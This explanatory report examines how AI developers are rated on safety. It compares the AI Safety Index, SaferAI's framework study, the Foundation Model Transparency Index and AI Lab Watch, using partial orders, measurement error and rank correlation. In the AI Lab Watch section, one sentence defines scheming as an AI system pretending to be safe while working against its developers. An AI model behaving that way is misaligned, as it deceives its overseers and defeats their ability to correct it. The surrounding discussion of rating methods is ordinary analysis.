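# Ranking AI developers on safety: noisy scores, partial orders and compound-decision rules

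## What does it mean to rank AI developers on safety?

AI safety ratings grade the companies that build advanced AI systems on how carefully they handle the risks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes its *AI Safety Index* (2026) twice a year, with a panel of seven outside experts grading nine developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI, scores 12 companies' policies for dealing with catastrophic risks. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), from a mostly academic team, scores 13 companies on how much they disclose.

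Such ratings often reach the public as a league table, a published list that ranks named organisations from best to worst. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, for instance, reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's index and that xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. In that index, Z.ai placed fifth with 0.88 points and Alibaba Cloud placed sixth with 0.87, on a scale that runs up to 4.3.

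Ranking AI developers on safety means judging which company in every pair is safer. These comparisons can fail for two unrelated reasons. Safety has several dimensions, so a company that leads on one may trail on another. Every score also contains error, and some companies' scores contain more than others'. Better data will reduce the error, but a ranking will still have to combine several dimensions into one.

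### What the ratings measure, and for whom

Goldstein and Spiegelhalter's 1996 paper on schools and hospitals, *League tables and their limitations*, sorted performance measures into inputs (staff per bed), processes (teaching time per pupil) and outcomes (exam results, deaths in surgery). AI safety ratings consist mostly of process measures. Raters look at whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities before release, who inside the company can stop a launch, and what it tells outsiders. One of the Future of Life Institute's six categories covers outcomes, including benchmark results and reported incidents, but the other five cover practices, plans and disclosures.

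A high rank does not mean that a company's models are safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) advises readers to treat the scores as a benchmark of how vendors govern themselves, because they do not certify how any model performs in use. Other projects examine the models directly. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes one that compares how models behave as autonomous agents; models with freely downloadable weights did worst. A company's safety practices and the danger its models pose are presumably related to some degree, but how closely is an open question. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better policies would mean less risk, but they present this link as an assumption.

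Their list of likely readers includes regulators, who can check policies against the law; investors, who can judge their exposure; firms that build products on a model, which can see what liability they might inherit; and campaigners, who can find material for their campaigns. Wan and colleagues add journalists, clients and consumers. These readers have different concerns. A hospital that buys a chatbot may worry most about patient privacy, and a campaigner about whether anyone can halt a dangerous training run.

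### Many dimensions

In *Invidious Comparisons*, a paper on the statistics of ranking, Gu and Koenker (2020) blame the popularity of rankings on a "league table mentality". They write that people rank schools, hospitals and films, although things with so many dimensions would allow partial orderings at best.

Suppose that three AI developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, differ on only two criteria: how well they test models before release, and how good their governance is, meaning who can stop a release and who checks on them. Each criterion runs from 0 to 100. Latent merit is the true quality that a score is meant to measure. Nobody observes it directly, but assume for now that we know it exactly.

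| Company | Testing | Governance | Composite, 60% testing | Composite, 50% testing | Composite, 40% testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80 | 50 | 68 | 65 | 62 |
| Birch | 60 | 70 | 64 | 65 | 66 |
| Cedar | 50 | 40 | 46 | 45 | 44 |

One company dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Alder and Birch both dominate Cedar, but they are incomparable with each other because each beats the other on some criterion. The result is a partial order, an ordering that leaves some pairs unranked because neither company is shown to be better. Here it ranks Alder and Birch above Cedar but not against each other. Further investigation could not rank the two, because the table already contains every relevant fact about them.

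Ranking Alder against Birch requires a decision about how much each criterion matters. A composite score is one number made by weighting and adding the scores on several criteria. If testing carries a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and governance carries the rest, Alder's composite is 50 + 30*w* and Birch's is 70 − 10*w*. Alder ranks first if *w* is more than ½, and Birch ranks first if it is less. Either way, the result is a total order, which ranks every pair without ties. At exactly ½, the result is a weak order, a ranking in tiers that allows ties within a tier, with Alder and Birch sharing the top tier and Cedar below them. Cedar's composite, 40 + 10*w*, is the lowest whatever the weights. In general, if one company dominates another, no choice of positive weights can reverse their order, so the partial order contains the comparisons on which people with different priorities can agree.

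A tie is different from incomparability, though the two are easily confused. Two companies are tied if they are equally good, so a small change breaks the tie. If Alder's governance score rises from 50 to 51, Alder moves ahead of Birch at equal weights. But the two remain incomparable, because Birch still has much better governance. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter describe the same situation in education, where which school is better depends on the child, because one may do more for pupils who arrive with low marks and another for pupils who arrive with high ones.

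Dominance is a demanding test, and companies can miss it narrowly. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed enough on nearly every indicator where OpenAI did, and on some where OpenAI didn't. The two exceptions concerned rewards for people who report flaws and how long the company keeps users' data. They write that Anthropic "essentially dominates" OpenAI, but by the strict definition the two companies are incomparable. Most readers would probably ignore the exceptions, which is reasonable but requires judging that those two indicators matter less than the rest.

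People who build indices have long argued about this. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) describes "aggregators", who think that a single figure can capture something real and that it attracts the attention of the press and policy-makers. "Non-aggregators" would publish only the separate indicators, because they regard any set of weights as arbitrary. The handbook takes no side, though it warns that a composite can hide a serious failing on one dimension. For example, a company with 95 for testing and 35 for governance would have the same equal-weight composite as Alder.

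Partial orders need no weights. They also need no common scale, as *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024) points out in its survey of the method, so a rater can compare letter grades without first turning them into numbers. But someone must still choose the criteria. Mistral, which came last in the summer index, told Axios that the index's approach penalises open models like its own, whose users can build in whatever safety controls their setting requires. Even if the objection is self-serving, the dispute is about what should count as safe practice, so a more accurate score on the existing criteria would not settle it.

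### Measurement error

Raters cannot observe latent merit directly. They use documents, survey answers and press reports to produce a score, which equals latent merit plus some error. The standard error is the typical size of the random part of that error, and a smaller standard error means higher precision. If a score averages *n* independent judgements that typically differ from the truth by *s*, its standard error is *s*/√*n*, so halving the standard error takes four times as many judgements.

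Some companies' scores are more precise than others because the evidence about them varies. Five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's summer index answered its survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, so the panel had to rely on information about them that was already public. Gu and Koenker call this difference in error between scores heterogeneous precision.

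Suppose Alder and Birch are open companies whose scores have a standard error of 3 on each criterion, and Cedar is a secretive one with a standard error of 12. Their latent merit, which the rater cannot see, is the same as before. The rater records the following scores.

| Company | Testing score | Governance score | Standard error of each | Composite, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 79 | 53 | 3 | 66 |
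| Birch | 62 | 68 | 3 | 65 |
| Cedar | 61 | 55 | 12 | 58 |

A league table built on the composite would list Alder, Birch and Cedar in that order, and would mislead readers about the gaps between them. Alder and Birch have the same true score at these weights, so Alder's one-point lead is noise. Cedar's true score is 20 points lower, but it appears to trail by only 7 or 8 because the errors in its scores happened to be large and favourable.

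The scores on the separate criteria are affected too. Cedar's governance score now exceeds Alder's by two points, so Alder no longer appears to dominate Cedar. Birch still appears to dominate Cedar, but only because it leads by one point on testing. The standard error of the gap between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Between Cedar and either rival, that is √(3² + 12²), or about 12.4, so a gap of one or two points is almost no evidence of which developer is better on that criterion.

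Alder leads Birch by 17 points on testing, and Birch leads Alder by 15 on governance. The standard error of each gap is about 4.2, so both leads are more than three times the standard error. The rater can therefore be confident that the two companies really are incomparable.

Suppose the rater gathers sixteen times as much independent evidence about Cedar, cutting the standard error of Cedar's scores to 3. The scores will probably settle near 50 and 40, and both rivals will clearly lead Cedar on both criteria. Alder and Birch then rank above Cedar whatever weights a reader gives the criteria, so two of the three pairs are ordered. More evidence about Alder and Birch would only confirm that each is better on a different criterion.

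The formula covers only random error, but real evidence can also contain systematic error. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate a company that manages risk well but writes little down, and may overrate one that promises much but does not follow through. Ten more people reading the same policy would repeat the mistake, though an independent audit might correct it. Some raters mark the gaps in public evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of AI products that act on a user's behalf, uses "None found" where no public information exists and "None" where a safeguard is confirmed absent.

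Gu and Koenker develop statistical methods within compound decision theory, the study of many similar decisions made together. These methods address only measurement error. Their paper assumes one noisy score per institution and a measure of its precision, and deliberately sets aside cases with several dimensions. Such methods can be applied to AI companies' overall scores only after someone has chosen the criteria and the weights.

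### A working meaning of "honest"

We call a ranking honest if it ranks one company above another only when the evidence and the stated value judgements support that order, and if it shows readers the evidence and the judgements. The evidence is the scores and their errors. The value judgements are the choice of criteria and, if there is a composite score, the weights. "Honest" describes the ranking, not the candour of the companies in it.

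The definition can be applied to the scores above by requiring a gap of two standard errors, a common convention. At equal weights, no pair of companies meets that bar, so an honest ranker would have to publish the three names in no order and note that the evidence on Cedar is thin. A ranker who openly gives testing 70% of the weight can put Alder ahead of Birch by 7.4 points, with a standard error of 3.2. Another who gives governance 80% can put Birch ahead of Alder by 8.6 points, with a standard error of 3.5. Neither can place Cedar. The two rankings contradict each other, but both are honest because each ranker discloses the choice of weights on which the order depends.

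Publishers of a ranking should state its weights even when they are equal. The Future of Life Institute averages its six categories for an overall score, and SaferAI weights its four dimensions evenly. Equal weighting may be a sensible default, but it reflects a view about what matters, and readers with a different view should be able to see whether the order would change. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) recommends printing the range of ranks that each member receives under different methods, which is an easy way to show this. The choice of weights could matter a great deal in its own comparison of countries, where a ranking with weights derived from the data correlated at only about 0.55 with the closest ranking from a standard averaging formula. For measurement error, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter had already asked for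 intervals around every estimate and rank, since ranks are especially sensitive to chance.

They also warned that "no amount of fancy statistical footwork" can make up for unsuitable data. A ranking could meet the definition of honesty even if its criteria have little to do with whether anyone gets hurt. Readers can at least see the criteria and object to them, as Mistral did.

The aggregators' complaint is still reasonable here, because a ranking with gaps makes a poor headline and some readers have to choose. A firm that needs one supplier cannot choose it from this partial order alone. But with good evidence on all three companies, it could rule out Cedar, then choose between Alder and Birch by deciding whether testing or governance matters more for its own use.

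## How do the main ratings turn evidence into a score?

Anyone rating an AI developer has to decide which documents count as evidence, how good each practice is and how much it matters. In the AI Safety Index, a panel of experts makes most of these decisions. SaferAI's researchers work through a long checklist they wrote, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index breaks transparency into 100 yes-or-no questions. Outsiders can check a score more easily when the rater splits the judgement into small parts, but the sum of those parts may miss what a reader wants to know about safety.

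### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its index since November 2024, most recently the Summer 2026 edition in July. Last winter's edition came out in December, so a fifth may follow soon.

The institute's staff first choose the companies. For the summer edition, they consulted Arena, a website that ranks AI models by users' votes, and looked for developers that had reached the top and were still investing in new models. They also require at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when they checked in April, but they kept it for one more edition because it was still investing heavily.

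They then gather evidence on 37 indicators, which are specific practices or results, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws or how its main model performs on a safety benchmark. Two new indicators cover serious incidents and military use. Most of the evidence is public, including research papers, policies, investigative journalism and the technical reports that companies release with their models. A 35-question survey fills some of the gaps, particularly on outside testing and on how employees can report dangers. The staff stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that they had to assume companies' official reports were truthful.

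The reviewers receive this material as grading sheets that list the evidence on each indicator by company. Some companies' entries contain far more detail than others. On biological and chemical weapons, the entry for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lists nine kinds of test, including 350 virology questions that the testers had kept private, and gives OpenAI's reasons for placing the model below its highest danger level. The entry for xAI's Grok 4.1 lists five areas of testing, with much less about method. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the entry is "Not Mentioned".

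Some of the evidence comes from other raters. The institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, along with the evidence behind SaferAI's own assessment. For research on extreme risks, the institute's staff start from a list compiled by AI Lab Watch, a scorecard described below. The reviewers still set the grades themselves, but the ratings are not fully independent of one another.

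The seven reviewers include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. Reviewers give companies letter grades only in the domains that match their own expertise, so some grades come from fewer than seven people. They grade companies against fixed standards rather than against each other, so all nine companies could in principle earn an A.

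Within a domain, each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. This matters most when the indicators are very different, as in the current harms domain, which combines four sets of benchmark results with privacy, watermarking, military work and the record of incidents. Reviewers praised Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results, while one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding against Meta over child safety. Several of the nine companies now seek defence contracts, but reviewers explicitly weighed military work only when they graded Anthropic. With fixed weights, they would have had to apply the same considerations to every company. They would also have had to weight a trivial incident and a fatal one equally, unless the rules separated the two in advance.

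The institute then converts the letters into numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A+ is worth 4.3, an A 4.0, an A- 3.7 and an F 0. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains. Suppose four reviewers grade Alder, the invented developer from the previous section, on risk assessment, and give it a C, two C+ grades and a B-. These are worth 2.0, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.7, so Alder's domain score is 2.325. One sixth of that, about 0.39, goes into its overall score.

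Because the domains have equal weight, an indicator counts for less in a domain that contains more of them. If a reviewer treats all the indicators within a domain alike, each of the four in existential safety is worth 1/24 of the overall score, while each of the ten in information sharing is worth 1/60. Publishing research on extreme risks would then count two and a half times as much as publishing a chatbot's standing instructions. That priority seems defensible, but it follows from how the institute grouped the indicators.

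The table gives the results, with the number of indicators in each domain in brackets. Existential safety means preparing for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment (6) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance (4) | Information sharing (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
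| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
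| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The full report gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table but a C+ in its text. The C is probably the intended grade, because it also appears in the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, where an arrow marks a drop from last winter's C+. All nine overall grades in the table also fit the rule that a company earns a letter grade only if its score reaches that grade's full value. A C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. By the same rule, Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04, and xAI, which got an F, missed a D- by 0.05.

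The letter grades alone don't determine the overall scores. Mistral's five Fs and one D- would average about 0.12 if each F counted as zero, yet its score is 0.33. Some reviewers must have given it better than an F in domains where its average still fell below a D-. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have the same letters in five domains, and Alibaba Cloud has the better letter in the sixth, but Z.ai ranks higher by 0.01. Z.ai must have scored slightly higher in at least one of the five domains where their letters match.

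The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This may help reviewers to be frank about powerful companies, but it prevents readers from seeing how much the reviewers disagreed. It also hides part of the value judgement, because readers know that the six domains count equally but not how each reviewer weighed the indicators within them.

### SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks

SaferAI rates a much narrower body of evidence, the companies' safety frameworks. These policies on catastrophic risks set out which risks a company watches for, which test results would concern it and how it would respond. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of these policies and disregarded everything else the companies had published, including research papers and technical reports on their models.

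*Towards quantitative AI risk management* presented SaferAI's earlier rating system, which graded companies out of 5. No company scored above 4, the threshold for "strong" risk management. SaferAI based those first ratings on all the public documents it could find. Stelling and colleagues give several reasons for later using only the companies' frameworks. Large companies publish more, which could inflate their scores. A research paper may describe something a company did once, whereas a framework commits it to continue. Technical reports also vary in detail from one model to the next, even within a company.

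The checklist has 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They fall under four dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One criterion is whether a company defines its risk tolerance, the most harm it will accept, for every type of risk. It could express this as a sum of money for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for biological weapons. A company can also meet this criterion by describing an unacceptable scenario.

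Each criterion receives one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A policy that never mentions the topic gets 0%, and one that addresses it in a structured way but leaves important gaps gets 50%. The marks are closer together at the ends because Stelling and colleagues think it matters more to distinguish no mention from a passing mention than to make fine distinctions in the middle. Vague wording lowers the mark, so a company that "may consider" a precaution scores less than one that promises it.

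One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed every score for consistency, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. The team scored 12 companies on 65 criteria, for a total of 780 scores. For each score, it published the relevant quotations, its reasoning and advice on how the company could improve, which together run to more than 100,000 words. A company can therefore dispute a score by pointing to the sentence it thinks SaferAI misread, which it can't do with the expert panel's grades.

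The four dimensions carry equal weight. Within each one, the researchers weighted the criteria by how important they judged them to be, and they published the weights. A company can meet a few of the criteria in either of two ways, for example by testing its models thoroughly itself or by having outsiders do it, and the better mark counts.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
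|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
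| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The arithmetic is easy to check by averaging each company's four dimensions, which gives 34.25% for Anthropic and 33.25% for OpenAI. The scores are low partly because the checklist describes what mature industries do, not what any AI company has managed so far. To show what is already feasible, Stelling and colleagues calculated the score of an imaginary company that matched the best policy on every criterion. That score is 51% in their abstract and 54% in their results. The discrepancy comes entirely from the analysis dimension, where the imaginary company scores 28% in the summary and 39% in the results. It does not affect the real companies' scores.

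A high mark shows that a policy contains a commitment, even if the commitment is weak. For example, Stelling and colleagues describe a company that scores well for setting danger thresholds but sets them so high that a dangerous model would not reach them. Another company might promise outside audits and then choose an auditor who lacks expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues also concede that reasonable people could disagree over whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%.

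According to a disclosure in a footnote, SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. Readers can check the published reasoning for favouritism. But even if the marking was fair, G42 may have had an advantage, because a policy written with SaferAI's help is likely to resemble SaferAI's idea of a good policy.

The table above scores 2025 policies and should not serve as a current ranking. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported a round of SaferAI ratings with 65 criteria in July 2025, and the study scores the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised the new version for weakening the company's promise to pause development on its own if its models became too dangerous. The institute dates SaferAI's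 latest update to July 2026.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues measure how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. They use 100 indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 concern what happens after release.

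Some of these indicators bear directly on safety, such as whether a company says who tested its model before release or what level of risk it would refuse to accept. Others have little to do with catastrophic risk, such as how much water the company used in training. Companies earn the points for disclosure, so one that publishes alarming test results earns as much as one that publishes reassuring ones. A company can also earn a point for some facts it does not know, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, if it says that it does not know and names the supplier that has the figure.

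The team invited 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven agreed. It prepared reports on six more that it considered too important to leave out, among them Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The remaining ten have no score. Microsoft and Nvidia, for instance, declined and are missing from this index, although SaferAI rates them.

For the six companies that did not report, team members searched public documents while an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude made a separate search. On average, the agent found information that the team had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information that the team had found on 8. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so the team reviewed everything it retrieved. The other ratings may also miss public information, since specialists who spent weeks on this task overlooked some on more than a tenth of the indicators.

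Two team members then scored every item separately and discussed any differences. The questions are specific enough to leave fairly little room for impressions. One asks for the five largest publicly available datasets that a company used to build its model, and Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* records a 0 for xAI. (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

All 13 companies, including those that had not cooperated, then received their draft scores and could challenge them. They had a week for a first reply, and many followed it with long email exchanges and meetings. The average company clarified, corrected or added to its disclosures on about 19 indicators. The average score rose by 9.71 points to 40.69, so nearly a quarter of the final average came from this stage. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

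Replies correct mistakes and lead companies to publish things they had kept private, but they also favour companies with staff to spare for the correspondence. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in. This is a minor problem in a transparency index, which measures something close to effort to disclose, but in a safety rating it would reward companies for good public relations.

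IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Writer and AI21 Labs were also in the top group, and Mistral was in the bottom group with xAI and Midjourney. The seven companies in between, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 36. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 points for data, computing power and other inputs, so nearly all the difference between their scores comes from the other 66 indicators.

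The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined. But they also rewrote the test, keeping only nine indicators the same, adding 55 new ones and making several others stricter. The list of companies changed too. Some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its computing power, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. It is difficult to tell from the averages how much of the 17-point fall reflects such cases and how much reflects the harder test.

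This project also discloses a connection to a company it rates. Kevin Klyman, one of its lead authors, joined Google in October 2025. The paper says the team had finalized the scores by then and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

### AI Lab Watch and ratings of models

Smaller projects can do without panels and teams of scorers. AI Lab Watch (2025) was a website on which one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, scored seven companies on their preparations for extreme risks. In July 2025 he gave Anthropic 27%, Google DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%.

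The weights of his seven categories ranged from 27% for risk assessment to 6% for planning. He based the weights on how important each category was and how much his criteria could reveal about it, and described both scores and weights as "largely judgment calls". Two categories, risk assessment and support for safety research, supplied about 21 of Anthropic's 27 points. Preparation for scheming, in which an AI system pretends to be safe while working against its developers, had the second-largest weight, but no company scored above 8% on it, so it did little to separate their overall scores.

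Stein-Perlman (2025), in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mainly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers, he replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and that he knew of no better substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 37% would mean, which is a fair question about any composite score.

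Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so its scores now describe the companies as they were more than a year ago.

Some newer projects, such as the tracker that Whitehead described in December 2026, rate models instead of companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, compares four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. A cost is easier to interpret than a grade point, and an outsider could in principle repeat the test. But the leaderboard covers only resistance to misuse, not who could stop a dangerous release.

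### The methods compared

None of the four company ratings includes a margin of error for a company's score. The transparency index comes closest, by reporting how often its two scorers agreed.

| Rating | What it measures | Who scores | How weights are set | Published uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | Nine companies' safety practices, disclosures and some outcomes | Seven outside experts, each in selected domains | Equal for six domains; each reviewer decides within a domain | None; individual grades are confidential |
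| SaferAI study, 2025 | What 12 companies' safety frameworks commit them to | Two researchers, with two more reviewing | Equal for four dimensions; researchers' judgement for the 65 criteria | None; written reasons for all 780 scores |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | How much 13 companies disclose | Two team members per item, with revisions after companies reply | One point for each of 100 indicators | Overall agreement between scorers; no margin for any company |
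| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Seven companies' preparations for extreme risks | One person | His own judgement | None |

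## Do different ratings put the companies in the same order?

All four company ratings cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The table ranks these five against each other, using 2025 scores because every rater has scores for that year. The Future of Life Institute published editions in July and December 2025, and the five companies came in the same order in both.

| Company | AI Safety Index | SaferAI study | AI Lab Watch | Transparency index |
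|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| xAI | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Anthropic comes first in every rating, but Google DeepMind ranges from second to fourth and Meta from third to fifth. The only two columns that match completely are AI Lab Watch and the transparency index, which is surprising because AI Lab Watch covers extreme risks, while in the index a company can earn a point for reporting its water use.

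Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings match. It is the share of pairs of companies that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and exactly reversed ones have a tau of −1. Each comparison in the next table uses every company that both ratings cover. AI Lab Watch is compared with the July edition of the AI Safety Index, and the other ratings with the December edition, because those editions are closest in date. The last column shows how often a random order would match at least as well.

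| Ratings compared | Companies in common | Pairs in opposite orders | Tau | Chance of a match this close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 5 | 2 of 10 | 0.60 | 12% |
| AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 2 of 15 | 0.73 | 3% |
| AI Safety Index and transparency index | 7 | 5 of 21 | 0.52 | 7% |
| SaferAI and AI Lab Watch | 6 | 2 of 15, and one tie | 0.67 | 4% |
| SaferAI and transparency index | 6 | 4 of 15 | 0.47 | 14% |
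| AI Lab Watch and transparency index | 6 | 2 of 15 | 0.73 | 3% |

The ratings agree to some extent, but five companies are too few to measure how much. Reversing a single pair changes tau by 0.2. Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind by one percentage point, and the Future of Life Institute put xAI ahead of Meta in December by 0.07 grade points. If both of these close pairs had been reversed, the tau between the two ratings would have been 1 instead of 0.6.

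Much of the agreement also comes from Anthropic's first place. Without Anthropic, the tau between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study falls to 0.33, and a random order of the other four companies would produce at least that much agreement 38% of the time. Even agreement above chance would show little, because no one expects the raters to rank companies at random. Some of the ratings also share evidence, which probably makes their results more alike.

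### Lessons from ESG ratings

Investors have dealt for longer with conflicting ratings from agencies that sell scores for companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of these agencies on 924 companies that all six had rated. The correlation between two agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

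To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories and estimated how much weight each agency gave to each category. This let them split the disagreement into three parts. Differences in measurement, or how agencies rate the same category, accounted for 56%. For example, one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases. Differences in scope, or what agencies choose to rate, accounted for 38%. One agency may count lobbying while another ignores it. Differences in weights accounted for only 6%. They also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall view of a company influenced its scores on individual categories.

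Agreement among AI safety ratings can hardly be compared with agreement among ESG ratings. The ESG correlation of 0.54 corresponds to a tau of about 0.36 if scores follow a bell curve, which is lower than any figure in the table. But the table covers only five to seven AI developers, with a wide gap between the leaders and the rest, while the ESG figure covers 924 companies. The ESG agencies also claim to measure roughly the same thing, whereas the transparency index is not presented as a measure of safety.

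No one can repeat the full calculation for AI developers. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon estimated the agencies' weights from data on hundreds of companies, but with five companies and six domains, many different sets of weights would fit the scores equally well. The three categories are still useful for working through a single disagreement by hand.

### Meta and Google DeepMind

Ratings disagree on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI's study puts Meta slightly ahead, at 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch's July 2025 scorecard puts Google DeepMind well ahead, at 21% to 5%, though Stelling and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's score as 20%. The Future of Life Institute has also put Google DeepMind well ahead in the last three editions of its AI Safety Index, with scores of 2.08 to 1.10 in December 2025.

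The weights explain almost none of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta in AI Lab Watch. Google DeepMind dominates Meta, scoring higher in all seven categories. Its lead is 16.4 points before rounding with Stein-Perlman's weights and would be 15.7 with equal weights.

In SaferAI's study, by contrast, which company is ahead depends on the weights. Meta leads Google DeepMind by 1 point on identifying risks, 6 on analysing them and 3 on governance, but trails by 7 on treating them. With equal weights, Meta leads by about three quarters of a point. Google DeepMind would lead if risk treatment counted for more than about 32% of the total and the other three shared the rest equally. Even if only risk treatment counted, Google DeepMind would lead by just 7 points, less than half its lead in AI Lab Watch.

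The rest must come from scope and measurement. Safety research accounts for 3.9 points of the gap in AI Lab Watch, which is a difference of scope because SaferAI gives no credit for published research. Risk assessment accounts for another 7.6 points, mostly because of measurement. Both ratings cover it, but Stein-Perlman looked at the tests companies run, while SaferAI looked at the commitments in their policies. Google DeepMind scored 29% for its testing and Meta scored 1%.

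Stelling and colleagues attribute the conflict to their own focus on explicit commitments. They found more in Meta's framework about how a model could lead to a catastrophe and how the company will monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". This explanation works fairly well for AI Lab Watch. It is incomplete for the AI Safety Index, because the two ratings conflict even in the index's separate domain for safety frameworks, where they cover nearly the same thing. The domain uses SaferAI's indicators, but in December the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+.

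One likely reason is that SaferAI checks whether a commitment exists, while the panel can also judge how good it is. In its December report, the institute praised Meta for setting thresholds based on outcomes, but said that the company would act only when the danger was already too high and that it was unclear who would decide. Reviewers who had just read about Google DeepMind's testing may also have graded its framework more generously. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

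Changes in SaferAI's own ratings also give some evidence that the scope of the evidence affects the order. In its October 2024 ratings, which drew on all public documents, Google DeepMind had twice Meta's score, according to Semafor. By July 2025, SaferAI had narrowed its evidence to the frameworks, and Meta was ahead. Google DeepMind objected that the new ratings did not take all its safety efforts into account. But Meta had also published a framework in the meantime, so the reversal could be due to Meta's conduct, SaferAI's method or both.

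Rating companies on their written policies does not always favour Meta either. In an earlier scoring of published safety policies, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%, even though Google DeepMind lost marks for not yet having published its policy on scaling up models responsibly.

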